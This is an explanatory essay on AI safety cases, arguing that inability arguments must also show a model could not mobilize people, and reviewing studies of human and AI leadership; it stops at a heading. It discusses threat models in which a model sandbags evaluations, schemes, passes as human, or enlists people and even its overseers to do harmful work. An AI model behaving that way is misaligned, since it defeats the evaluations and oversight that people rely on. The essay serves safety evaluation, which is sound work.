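# Human baselines and danger thresholds for AI leadership ability in inability arguments

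## What an inability argument claims, and how leading people could defeat it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Nuclear plants, aircraft and autonomous vehicles have them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the method to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics doubted that checking a design against a list of rules made developers think hard enough about what could go wrong. Reviewers of a safety case presume the system is unsafe until the developer gives them a convincing argument that it is safe.

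The simplest argument in a safety case for an AI model is the inability argument, the argument that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried and nothing restrained it. Such arguments have mostly relied on tests of technical skill, such as hacking or biology. But a model that lacks a skill might get people who have it to do the work. An inability argument therefore also depends on the model's leadership ability, which is its ability to recruit people, give them direction, coordinate their work and keep them working towards a goal.

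### The argument step by step

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard version of the inability argument. It compares the developer's job to showing that a robber will not steal a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, so the diamond is safe even if nobody guards it. In the paper's other three kinds of argument, the robber is in jail (control), the robber is firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness), or a reliable security firm vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

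To make an inability argument, the developer first needs a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers. The team lists unacceptable outcomes and, for each one, the strategies the model or its users might use to cause it if every restriction were removed, as if anyone could download and run the model.

Trying those strategies out would be dangerous, so the red team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tests chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the dangerous plan. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the danger is that terrorists use a model to develop a bioweapon, and the test is whether the model correctly answers more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. For a model that survives on the internet by earning money and copying itself, the test is whether it can set up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid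 jobs. For a model that breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal another model, the test is whether it can spot weaknesses in a login system from a list of relevant information. Failure is more informative than success, because even a model that can open a Mechanical Turk account may be a long way from living off the internet, and one that cannot is surely further from it.

Next the developer has to show that the model fails these tasks after serious elicitation, which means trying to get the model to perform as well as it can. Testers usually do the tasks themselves, train the model on records of how they did them, and test it again. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after such training as strong evidence, though they acknowledge that researchers do not yet understand well when the method works. A model that fails might still be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations didn't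 show, the examples might have been too few or too alike, or the model might be sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming.

The model must also keep failing for as long as it is in use. A model that knows too little biology at release could learn the missing steps from hundreds of conversations with biology professors, if its developer lets it learn from them. Outsiders can retrain any model whose weights, the numbers that make it up, are public. Better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can also make a model more capable without retraining.

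The last claim is that the testers have thought of the plans that the model or a malicious user would think of. Clymer and colleagues concede that no red team will find every plan, and ask only that the team be competitive with the attackers it stands in for.

Because so much of this is uncertain, developers want a margin of safety between the hardest task a model can do and the easiest task that would be dangerous. Measuring it requires a series of increasingly difficult tasks. If a model can do only the easy ones, and a real cyberattack is several steps harder, the inability argument can still hold even if the developer is somewhat wrong about elicitation or future scaffolding. The early language model GPT-2 had a very wide margin. Clymer and colleagues think an inability argument can be strong when the margin is large, but they rate its "scalability" as weak, since a model able to automate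 half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, uses the same structure. Its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* warns that confidence should fall as test results approach the level that would count as dangerous, because doubts about the tests and the level itself then matter more.

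### The premise about people

If a model fails to spot the weaknesses in the login system, that is good evidence that it could not break into the servers by its own skill. It is much weaker evidence that the model could not find someone who knows how, or befriend an employee who already has a password. Concluding from the failed test that the plan would fail assumes that the model would have to do the work itself.

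Clymer and colleagues nearly address this in a footnote, where they mention that AI systems might collaborate with bad actors to develop weapons of mass destruction. In a section on what many AI systems could do together, they suggest measuring how the quality of bioweapon research changes as the number of systems grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000. That section doesn't include a similar measurement of how much a model gains from working with 10 or 100 people.

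One could reply that recruiting people is just another strategy for the red team to list. Formally that is right. It still helps to give the matter its own line, because no hacking exercise or biology quiz is evidence about it either way. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. To cause a catastrophe, the model would need certain difficult work done, such as breaking into a secure network.
2. The model cannot do that work itself, since it fails the proxy tasks even after serious elicitation.
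3. It will go on failing them for as long as it is in use.
4. The testers have thought of the plans that the model would think of.
5. **The model could not get people to do the work for it (the mobilization premise).**
6. Therefore the model could not cause a catastrophe, even if it tried and nothing restrained it.

Mobilization means getting people to act together, not merely to agree. Premises 3 and 4 also apply to mobilization, so a model that could not mobilize anyone at release must remain unable to do so, and the testers must consider the organizations it might try to build as well as the code it might try to write.

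Premise 5 is reasonable to believe for many plans. Skilled people can refuse, ask who is paying, or go to the police, and the more of them a plan needs, the more likely one of them is to do so. But a developer who relies on these reasons should state and test them, and reporting only technical scores does neither.

The importance of premise 5 depends on the plan. If the plan needs only technical work, people can substitute for skills the model lacks, so premises 2 and 5 must both hold. Other plans need people for physical labour, access to buildings or sheer numbers, and even a model with every technical skill could not carry them out alone. For these plans, premise 5 could support the conclusion without premise 2. Premise 5 therefore becomes more valuable to a developer as the technical premises cease to hold.

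Persuasion is only one part of leading people, so a high or low score on a persuasion test leaves most of premise 5 untested. Suppose a model persuades someone that a flooded village hall is worth repairing. The persuasion is over when the person agrees, but the repair still has to be organised. Suppose twenty people have a month to do it. The floor cannot go down until the walls are dry, the electrician has to come before the plasterer, three volunteers stop turning up in the second week, and two others want the same job. Someone has to notice all this, rearrange the work and keep people coming. A model could win every argument about whether to repair the hall and still leave it half finished. People can also lead well without being persuasive speakers, as many who run building sites do.

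### Which baseline, and which threshold

To test premise 5, a developer has to choose which people to compare the model with, such as ordinary managers, chief executives or organizers of political movements. The measured performance of those people is the human baseline. The developer also has to set a danger threshold, the measured level at which the claim that the model could not mobilize people no longer holds.

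In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) show how a human baseline can be used to set a danger threshold in cybersecurity. They start with the easiest ways to do harm, reasoning that a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. In their example, a technical non-expert wants to attack critical national infrastructure, and the model crosses the threshold if it raises that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. To measure where that threshold lies, testers would record how non-experts and apprentices score on hacking puzzles with only internet search to help them. Goemans and colleagues treat the choice of tasks and the choice of threshold as separate claims. They also warn that people in a study may have different motives and constraints from real attackers, which makes even a carefully measured baseline uncertain.

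In that template, the baseline yields a threshold only if we also judge that an apprentice's skill is enough to be dangerous. Such judgements can be wrong. In a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight has stopped everyone less skilled from sabotaging their employers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) gave counterexamples in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in August 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of erroneous orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million. Both were accidents that took access to the right system but no stealth. A model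 could therefore fall well short of the best humans and still be able to cause severe harm.

Comparing a model with human managers could overstate or understate the danger of its leadership ability. An ordinary manager works with a payroll, contracts and an existing firm, and might recruit nobody without them. A model as good as that manager could therefore be harmless, while a much worse model could be dangerous if thousands of copies each led a few people badly. A developer can't determine which is true from the comparison alone, and needs a separate argument about how many people a dangerous plan requires, what they would have to do, and for how long.

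### Where inability arguments stand in late 2026

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) predicted that inability arguments would eventually fail for sufficiently advanced systems. This has begun to happen in cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level, at which a model can attack well-defended systems without human help.

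AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, then gave results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

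AISI tested the models with their safeguards switched off. This is the right test for an inability argument, which concerns the unrestricted model, but the results do not show what members of the public can do with the models. A fairer reason for caution is that a setup error gave the models some extra starting access. Even so, premise 2 would be hard to assert sincerely for either model today. The change was also fast. AISI had reported the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended network only in April 2026, so a developer who measured a margin of safety that spring could have lost it by the end of the year.

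In other cases, the problem is more with the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and notes that some developers could not rule out dangerous biological or chemical abilities in their own models. Barrett and colleagues judged that Gemini's failures on stealth tests were moderate evidence that it lacked top human-level stealth on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack it in real use. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks the DeepMind case to rely on control measures, and finds that many of the remaining objections would defeat an inability argument made on its own. It also finds strong reasons to drop the inability branch altogether.

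Even so, inability claims will probably remain part of other arguments. As AISI points out, an argument that safeguards prevent misuse still needs the claim that the model is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. One way a model could cause such harm is by enlisting the staff who are supposed to oversee it, so the argument again depends on premise 5.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the more basic objection that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without much of the method. In the industries that developed it, beginning with British nuclear power in 1965, a safety case follows a system from early design until it goes out of service. The AI versions mostly argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because tests found nothing wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues argue that aircraft are safe because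 of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that flying one without a crash is only part of the evidence. They want developers to begin with a systematic analysis of hazards, and they worry about "paper safety", in which the document rubber-stamps a decision. They also find flaws in how AI safety cases are constructed. For example, the template by Goemans and colleagues bases a claim about novel cyberattacks directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two.

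The complaint is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, who ask auditors to keep monitoring a deployed system and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines the case. It applies more strongly to the period before deployment. Barrett and colleagues observe that developers are trying to build many of the capabilities that must be absent for a case like DeepMind's to hold. Leadership ability is an obvious candidate, since customers will pay for a model that can run a project. A developer who has trained a model to manage teams has evidence about premise 5 that a failed test at release might not reveal.

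## Measuring how much a leader adds, and how AI managers perform in controlled tests

To test premise 5, that a model could not get people to do the work for it, a developer needs a measure of leadership ability. Whether the group succeeds is not enough, because success depends on more than the leader. If the twenty people repairing the flooded village hall include an electrician and two retired builders, they will probably finish under almost anyone. A leader who gets the floor down a week late with twenty beginners may have contributed far more. Luck also matters, since walls dry faster in a warm month.

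A simple model separates these influences:

*group score = leader effect + followers' skill + task difficulty + noise*

A group's performance, *G*, can be written as *G = L + F + D + e*. The leader effect, *L*, is the part that depends on who leads the group, after accounting for the followers' skill and the task. *F* is what the followers' skill contributes, *D* is how far the task raises or lowers everyone's score, and *e* is everything else. One group's result gives us only the total, *G*.

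Repeated random assignment lets researchers estimate *L* from *G*. If they assign followers at random, no leader has better followers on average, and if every leader faces the same tasks, *D* is the same for all of them. When each leader leads many groups, *F* and *e* average out, and any remaining difference between two leaders' averages reflects *L*. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so with six groups it is about 40% of its size with one.

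Adding the terms assumes that a good leader helps a strong group as much as a weak one. Some leaders surely suit some followers better than others, but the method averages over these differences.

### An experiment with 249 leaders

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) used repeated random assignment to test whether people who lead AI agents well also lead people well. Each of their 249 leaders worked with six groups of three human followers and six groups of three AI followers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Roughly half the leaders began with people and the rest with AI agents, so that practice would not favour either kind of group.

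The groups solved "hidden profile" puzzles, in which each member holds clues that the others lack. In one, the group must identify a rare fish and the virus infecting it, with five possible answers to each question. Every member gets four public clues and four private ones. Some clues eliminate an answer, and others are irrelevant, such as where a species migrates. The followers can write only to the leader, who has to get the clues from them, combine them and keep track of time. The leader then divides 100 points among the five answers. Sometimes the clues leave two answers equally likely, so the best response is 50 points on each. The closer the leader comes to the correct division, the higher the group scores.

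Leaders made a large difference. Replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better raised a group's performance by about 0.65 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. Leaders one standard deviation above average got 53% of the problems right, compared with 10% for those one standard deviation below. The weaker leaders' answers were close to what someone would give without learning anything from the followers.

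Weidmann and colleagues also report that the leader's identity alone explains 57% of the variation in group performance when followers are AI and 50% when they are human. Both figures somewhat overstate how much leaders matter, because with only six groups per leader, giving each leader a separate average would account for about a sixth of the variation even if every score were pure chance. Squaring the 0.65 gives a better estimate of about 42%, which is still a lot for one person in a group of four.

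Some of this comes from skills that have little to do with leading, such as fast typing or a talent for logic puzzles, so the researchers had tested each leader's typing, fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) and performance on a solo version of the puzzle. After they adjusted for these skills, the leader effect fell to around 0.55 standard deviations. *Leadership Skills* (2025), a summary by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives slightly lower adjusted figures of about 0.52 with AI followers and 0.46 with human ones.

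The study's main result is a correlation of 0.81 between a leader's effect on human groups and the same leader's effect on AI groups. This figure is corrected for measurement error, because six groups give only a noisy estimate of a leader's effect, and noise in both tests lowers the measured correlation. The uncorrected correlation was 0.67. After controlling for the leaders' typing, puzzle skill and intelligence, the corrected correlation was 0.69 and the uncorrected one was 0.52. The uncorrected correlation is the relevant one when using a single leader's AI score to predict how that leader would do with people.

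Good leaders asked more questions than bad ones, had more back-and-forth in their conversations, and used "we" and "us" more, but they did not write more words. They also did better on tests of intelligence, reading emotions in faces and allocating resources, but did not differ in age, gender, ethnicity or education. People who overrated their own performance were more eager to lead.

Leaders who expressed more positive emotion did better with human followers, and this association was the strongest among the five communication measures. It was about half as strong with AI followers. This matters for testing models because a leader who is good at cheering people up gains less from it in the AI test.

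The AI test was much cheaper and more practical. It cost $23 per person tested and ran by itself, while the human version cost $114, needed two researchers to supervise it, and required many people to be online at the same time.

#### From a leader's score to a team's gain

Suppose group scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and one leader's six groups score 8, 4, 11, 3, 9 and 7 points higher than we would expect from their followers and tasks. The average is 7, so this leader seems to add 7 points.

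Seven points is probably too high, because a leader with a high average is likely to have had some good luck. The 0.65 figure means that leaders' true effects have a standard deviation of 6.5 points on this scale, so their variance (the standard deviation squared) is about 42. The total variance is 100, which leaves 58 for everything else. Averaging over six groups cuts the 58 to just under 10. The share of the 7 points to attribute to the leader is then 42 / (42 + 10), or about 81%, which gives an expected gain of 5.7 points. If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move an average group ahead of about 71% of groups.

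With only one group, the same calculation would be 42 / (42 + 58) = 0.42, so a leader who beat expectations by 7 points would have an expected effect of about 3 points. This is a reason to distrust any demonstration in which a model leads one team to one success or one failure.

### Putting a model in the leader's seat

The study shows that AI agents can stand in for followers when we measure human leaders. It didn't measure how well any model leads, because every leader was human. To measure a model with the same method, testers could have it lead many randomly drawn groups of three people on the same puzzles and compare its average score with the human leaders' scores.

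Suppose the model's groups scored 0.3 standard deviations below the average human-led group. Dividing by 0.65 puts the model 0.46 standard deviations below the average human leader, or ahead of roughly a third of them. A person gets tired after a few sessions, but testers can run the same model with a hundred groups, which would estimate its average to within about 0.15 standard deviations. The model may rank differently among working managers than among these 249 people, because skill may vary by a different amount among managers.

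A model acting as leader types almost instantly and can take in all the clues at once. Weidmann and colleagues' adjustment for such skills is based on the range found in people, so we can't reliably extend it to a leader that types a thousand words in a few seconds. Testers could slow the model down to human speed. Or they could report the unadjusted effect, which is arguably more relevant to a safety case, since a group that succeeds because its leader thinks fast has still succeeded. But a model could then get a high score mainly by being good at puzzles.

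The model's score also depends on the instructions and software that testers choose for it. Different choices may produce quite different leaders, whereas a human leader brings one set of habits to all six groups. Finally, the followers may behave differently if they know that a machine is leading them.

### Models managing simulated workers

The most detailed test of models as managers uses no real human followers. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator in which a "Manager Agent" runs a project for a client. The agent can split the work into tasks, decide which tasks must come first, assign them to workers, inspect the results and send messages. The workers, who may join or leave partway through, are AI agents and simulated humans. The client is also simulated, and its top priority can change between cost, speed and quality.

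Masters and colleagues used 20 projects, including an airline launch, a marketing campaign and a contract negotiation. They ran each project five times with each of three managers, all based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and allowed at most 100 management actions per run. For the random manager, the simulator picked the type of action at random and the model only filled in the details. The step-by-step manager reasoned about the state of the project and chose its next action freely. The assign-all manager read the plan once, gave every task to the worker who seemed best suited, and did no further managing.

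| Manager | Goal completion (0 to 1) | Keeping to constraints (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Step-by-step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assign-all | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that assigned all the tasks in the first step and then did nothing more achieved the most. The step-by-step manager was slow, averaging 46.9 hours per project against 2.7 for the random manager, mostly because later tasks had to wait for simulated humans to finish earlier ones. Assigning everything at once shortened 16 of the 20 projects and cut almost 83 hours from the marketing campaign. It did best on projects with many tasks, such as product launches. In paperwork-heavy projects such as contract negotiations, the step-by-step manager followed the rules better, scoring 0.579 against 0.419.

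This experiment gives all three managers the same workers and projects, which holds *F* and *D* in the formula fixed, so the differences in the table are differences in *L*. The underlying model was also the same, so the gap of 0.19 in goal completion between the step-by-step and assign-all managers comes entirely from how the researchers set the model up. A developer who had tried only the step-by-step version would have greatly underestimated GPT-5 as a manager, which is the dangerous kind of error in an inability argument.

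We can't use the scores to compare GPT-5 with people, because no human manager ran the same projects. The scores are also old. GPT-5 is several releases behind GPT-6.2 Astra, and Masters and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4.1 suggests that management improves along with reasoning. GPT-5 broke tasks into smaller ones 14 times as often as GPT-4.1 and set up 26 times as many links between tasks, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked for progress reports. GPT-5 also achieved more of the projects' goals.

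Active management also made results slightly worse in a more recent experiment. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, had teams of five AI agents write business reports on 43 gaming laptops. Each team wrote its report twice, once with a manager who could only comment and once with a manager who could reject a colleague's work and demand up to two revisions. Everything else stayed the same. The reports averaged 4.72 out of 5 for usefulness without this authority and 4.62 with it.

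The damage seems to have come from the revisions. First drafts under the powerful manager were as good as the other team's reports, but the finished versions contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Agachan and colleagues link this to language models' tendency to give in when someone in authority criticises them. The result may therefore not apply to human teams, where an experienced writer may tell the manager that the criticism is wrong. It also suggests that practice leading AI followers could teach a model the wrong habits for leading people, or the reverse. AI judges scored the reports, and the result for clarity of writing depended partly on which judges the researchers used.

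How a manager assigns tasks also affects whether people want to stay. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people and 21 language models to play a manager who assigns each task to either an AI system or a human worker, given how accurate each would be and how much the human would enjoy the task. People were willing to give up 1 point of accuracy for 3 points of the worker's enjoyment when the stakes were low, but required 6 points when the stakes were high. The models shifted much further. At high stakes, 11 of the 21 required more than 20 points of enjoyment, which in this experiment meant they almost always chose the more accurate option.

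That may be a sensible policy for an employer, but it could work badly with volunteers, who can leave if they dislike what they are doing and are perhaps most needed when the stakes are high. However, the models in this study made only hypothetical choices, and they might choose differently if they could see volunteers leaving.

### How people respond to an AI manager

The experiment closest to premise 5 is by Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati (2026), in *Generative AI Agents and Coordination at Work*. An AI manager coordinated human workers through communication alone and raised their teams' performance. The researchers preregistered the study, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards. Agachan and colleagues, who share an author with that study, report the direction of the effect but not its size. The direction is still useful evidence, because a model without money or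 legal standing would also have only communication to work with. A developer can no longer defend premise 5 by saying that models cannot coordinate people at all.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on Mechanical Turk that found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, perceived fairness or willingness to continue. In a survey by the same researchers, people strongly disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equal, but the contrast is a reason to be wary of using opinion polls as evidence for premise 5, because people's answers about whether they would follow a machine may not reliably predict whether they will.

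In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) tested how much unfavourable treatment workers would accept. They paid 382 players of the video game Minecraft to try to make an iron pickaxe in three ten-minute rounds. After each round a manager rated the player as a beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned them nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Some players had a skilled human player as their manager, some had a human advised by an algorithm, and the rest had one of two automatic managers. The rule-based manager judged how quickly players progressed through the steps towards a pickaxe, and the decision-tree manager was trained on people's ratings of recorded games.

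Human managers were generous, rating 46% of attempts as advanced, while each automatic manager rated 1% that highly. Average pay was 29 cents a round under human managers, 18 under the rule-based manager and 11 under the decision-tree manager. Players under the rule-based manager did not find their treatment less fair, and Dong and colleagues found no clear drop in their motivation. Perceived fairness and motivation both fell under the decision-tree manager.

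Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating from a machine less personally. In support, players whose human manager was following the algorithm's advice again judged fairness by whether the rating matched their opinion of themselves. But the claim that motivation didn't fall with the lower pay is weaker than the title implies. The estimated change in motivation under the rule-based manager was −0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.05. That interval includes −0.14, the change under the decision-tree manager, so the experiment can't exclude an equally large drop under the rule-based manager.

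Neither automatic manager was a language model, and neither could talk to the players. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers also switched off communication for the human managers. The experiment therefore studies whether people accept a machine's judgement and doesn't test whether a machine can give them direction.

Other research finds a clear preference for human managers. Li and Bitterly (2025), in *AI Managers May Be Efficient. Do Workers Trust Them?*, surveyed 400 food delivery workers in two Chinese cities. Half worked under an algorithm that assigned orders, fined them for delays and could dismiss them. The others used the same app but also had human managers, and they trusted their management more. Those managers also corrected unfair assignments and helped workers challenge fines, so the workers may simply have trusted the people who treated them better.

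To separate the two, Li and Bitterly asked 400 US employees to imagine working for a delivery company under either an AI system or a human regional manager, with the same pay and monitoring. Again, employees trusted the AI less. In further studies with more than 1,500 US employees, the gap was large when people wanted emotional support, as in a personal crisis. For routine matters such as coordinating deliveries or time off, a reliable AI manager could earn about as much trust as a human one. Li and Bitterly attribute the gap to people's doubt that a machine cares about them, however kind its messages are.

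This penalty applies only if the followers know that their manager is an AI. Li and Bitterly kept the manager's words and decisions the same and changed only whether they were attributed to a human or an AI. A developer who wants to use people's distrust as support for premise 5 would therefore also have to show that the model could neither pass as a human nor use a willing human to relay its instructions.

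People's attitudes to AI managers also depend on what the manager has just done for them. Trinity College Dublin's *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers* describes trials in which teams of three worked under a human or AI manager who chose one member for an extra award. Participants began with no strong preference for either kind of manager, but their views changed markedly with experience. In a later pair of experiments with 2,505 people, Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, told players that an AI manager would give the best of them a £0.50 bonus, but actually picked the winner at random.

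In the experiment that described the manager in writing, winners thought it fairer, more competent and a better leader than losers did. Describing the manager as capable mattered much less, though it made losers judge the manager less harshly. These managers only handed out a prize, but if the result holds more generally, a model could win a good deal of loyalty by giving people things they want, even if it isn't an especially good leader.

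Resentment may take longer to appear. *From Tool to Agent*, a 2026 study of workers' accounts of AI in their workplaces, found that when a system took over coordination, people had fewer occasions to talk to one another about the work. The study treats those conversations as the place where workers learned from mistakes and repaired them. Junior workers in particular felt that they were complying with a system they had little part in shaping. They wanted to be able to challenge recurring patterns in how it assigned work, which a button for appealing single decisions would not have allowed. An hour-long experiment would miss these effects.

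### Unpaid followers, long projects and opponents

Most of the human followers in these experiments had agreed to take part, for pay, before they met their leader. The experiments therefore don't test whether a leader can recruit followers, which may be the hardest part of leadership for a model with no money to pay them. A fee also keeps people working on a task they find pointless, at least until the session ends. Testers could measure how much of a leader's effect depends on the fee by letting followers leave at any time with full payment and counting how many stay.

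A test's length matters because small differences in how well leaders retain people add up over time. Suppose two leaders each start with 100 volunteers. The first loses 5% of the remaining group each week and the second loses 2%. After one week the difference is three people, which a tester could attribute to chance. After half a year, the first leader has about 26 volunteers and the second has about 59. Dong and colleagues' experiment lasted around 40 minutes, and a hidden profile puzzle ends when the leader submits an answer. Such tests could give both leaders the same score. Long projects also bring problems that short ones don't, such as quarrels, broken promises and the need to replace someone who knew how everything worked.

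These groups also had no one trying to stop them from succeeding. Followers in the puzzle have no reason to hide or invent clues, and they can't confer without the leader knowing. Dong and colleagues' players couldn't talk to each other either, so they couldn't discover that everyone's pay was low and refuse together to continue. A model recruiting people for something harmful would face refusals, informers and rivals with better offers, which should make mobilizing people harder than the laboratory results suggest. A model that is much better at spotting liars than at solving puzzles could have an advantage against such opposition, and a tester could check for that by paying one follower in each group to mislead the leader.

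## Ordinary managers and chief executives as the baseline

"Human level" on an AI test can refer to very different groups of people. *VISTA* (2026), which tests models on games and visual puzzles, takes its human scores from four studies. One tested 486 members of the public with no special training, another tested 106 people recruited through an online service, and a third tested 16 adults with university degrees. The fourth tested two graduate students in computer science, one of them a novice player, and *VISTA* uses only the novice's score.

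A fair human baseline needs a defined population and enough people to represent it, and they should have the same task, tools, time and incentives as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how testers found them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

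*TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well models choose research experiments, comes close to matching the conditions for humans and models. Its 24 human experts had the same computing budget, time limit and coding agent as the models, and the testers paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, gave two people per task roughly the same conditions as the agent. It also let them use an AI coding assistant, whereas *TasteVal* banned AI help with designing experiments. Leadership testers would also have to decide whether to allow AI help, because the results of a manager who drafts every message with a chatbot would partly reflect the chatbot's ability.

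When only two people attempt each task, the result depends heavily on which one the testers count. The agent in *AppSci-Bench* trailed the stronger person on most tasks, yet neither side was consistently ahead. *TasteVal* uses the best human attempt on each task, so its baseline tends to rise with the number of people who try. If skill follows a bell curve, the better of two randomly chosen people scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the population mean, and the best of ten scores 1.54 above. A high baseline is useful for tracking progress, but in an inability argument it can understate the danger, because a model could fall short of the best of ten people and still lead better than most.

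The median doesn't rise as testers recruit more people, and it also takes fewer people to measure. With 100 people, the error in the median is about an eighth of a standard deviation. Finding where the top 1% begins by ranking people's scores would take about 900 people for the same precision.

### How much ordinary managers differ

*The Value of Bosses* (Lazear, Shaw and Stanton, 2012) measured the differences between supervisors at a very large service company. From June 2006 to May 2010, the company's computers timed the customer transactions of 23,878 workers under 1,940 bosses. An average team had nine workers, who each handled about ten transactions an hour. Workers changed bosses three or four times a year, so the researchers could estimate a boss's effect from how much workers' speed changed when they joined or left that boss's team.

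A boss one standard deviation above average raised the whole team's output by 4.74 transactions an hour. Replacing a boss at the 10th percentile with one at the 90th added about 12, slightly more than an extra worker would. Lazear and colleagues stress that bosses vary far more than workers, whose standard deviation was 1.33. The figure for bosses is larger because it adds up a boss's effect on nine people, while the figure for workers covers one person. Per team member, the standard deviation for bosses is about 0.52 transactions an hour, so a worker's speed still depends more on the worker than on the boss.

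About 35% of the effect remained six months after the worker moved on, and 26% remained after a year. Workers with better bosses were also more likely to stay at the company, which is evidence that ordinary managers differ in how well they keep people working towards a goal as well as in how much they speed them up.

Every team had a boss, so these figures can't show how much a boss adds compared with having none. To estimate that gain, Lazear and colleagues assumed that a boss at the 10th percentile is worth as much as a worker at the 90th. Under this assumption, the average boss adds about 18 transactions an hour, or 1.75 times what an average worker produces. That is consistent with the company paying bosses 1.5 to 2 times as much as workers, but the estimate still depends on the assumption. For premise 5, that a model could not get people to do the work for it, the gain over having no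 boss matters more than the differences between bosses. A model much worse than the median boss could still be dangerous if a group achieves far more with it than with no leader.

The company's bosses mostly taught and encouraged people, and rarely assigned tasks. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, designed a laboratory task that included assigning and monitoring work. They recruited 555 people and randomly assigned each of the 186 managers to four teams with two workers each. A team had eight minutes to solve numerical, spatial and analytical problems, and its score was the lowest of its three results. Managers could see this score but not which type of problem it came from. Each worker could see the result for the type they were working on, so a good manager had to keep asking workers for their results and move them to where they were needed.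 Workers received a flat fee, so managers couldn't motivate them with money.

A manager one standard deviation above average raised a team's score by 0.22 standard deviations, after adjusting for everyone's problem-solving skill. Without that adjustment the gain was 0.28, about the same as the 0.27 from a one standard deviation rise in the workers' problem-solving skill. The comparable figure in the hidden profile experiment by Weidmann, Xu and Deming was 0.65. In those puzzles only the leader could combine the clues and give an answer, so a bad leader could do more damage. A baseline from one task therefore can't be carried over to another. The 0.22 is also less certain than it looks, because the estimate among the 90 managers chosen by lottery was 0.18, and chance could explain it (*p* = 0.19).

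The other 96 managers got the job because they were the keenest to have it. Their teams scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower than the lottery managers' teams. That difference is only weak evidence that eager managers are worse, but the researchers could reject the idea that they are better. The eager managers were more overconfident, and those on LinkedIn listed more management skills (4.1 on average, against 2.4). Testers who advertise for "experienced leaders" could therefore get a baseline below the median without realising it. Drawing managers at random from a list of everyone in the job would avoid this.

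The people in this laboratory were not typical managers. On average, they were 25 and had two and a half years of work experience, and two thirds were graduate students. To find out whether the results applied elsewhere, Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues looked up the managers' careers. Among the 73 with usable LinkedIn records, a laboratory score one standard deviation higher was associated with 0.16 more promotions a year, compared with a base rate of 0.25.

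They also studied store managers at a South American grocery chain with 500 stores. A manager one standard deviation above average raised a store's sales by 25%, or $4.1 million a year. This effect is much larger than in the laboratory or at the service company. Some of it may be luck, because the researchers used the same sales records to identify the better managers and to measure what they added. The chain also chose which managers to move, and only 12.9% of the 225 managers surveyed worked in more than one store. Gains from moves to better stores roughly matched losses from moves to worse ones, as we would expect if the chain was not matching managers to particular stores.

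In both settings, a test of allocating scarce resources was the best or nearly the best predictor of good management. The test is quick and needs no followers, so it would be easy to give to a model, but a model could get full marks and still be unable to lead three people. Test scores had a correlation of 0.23 with performance among the lottery managers, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation between them.

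### Turning a percentile into a score

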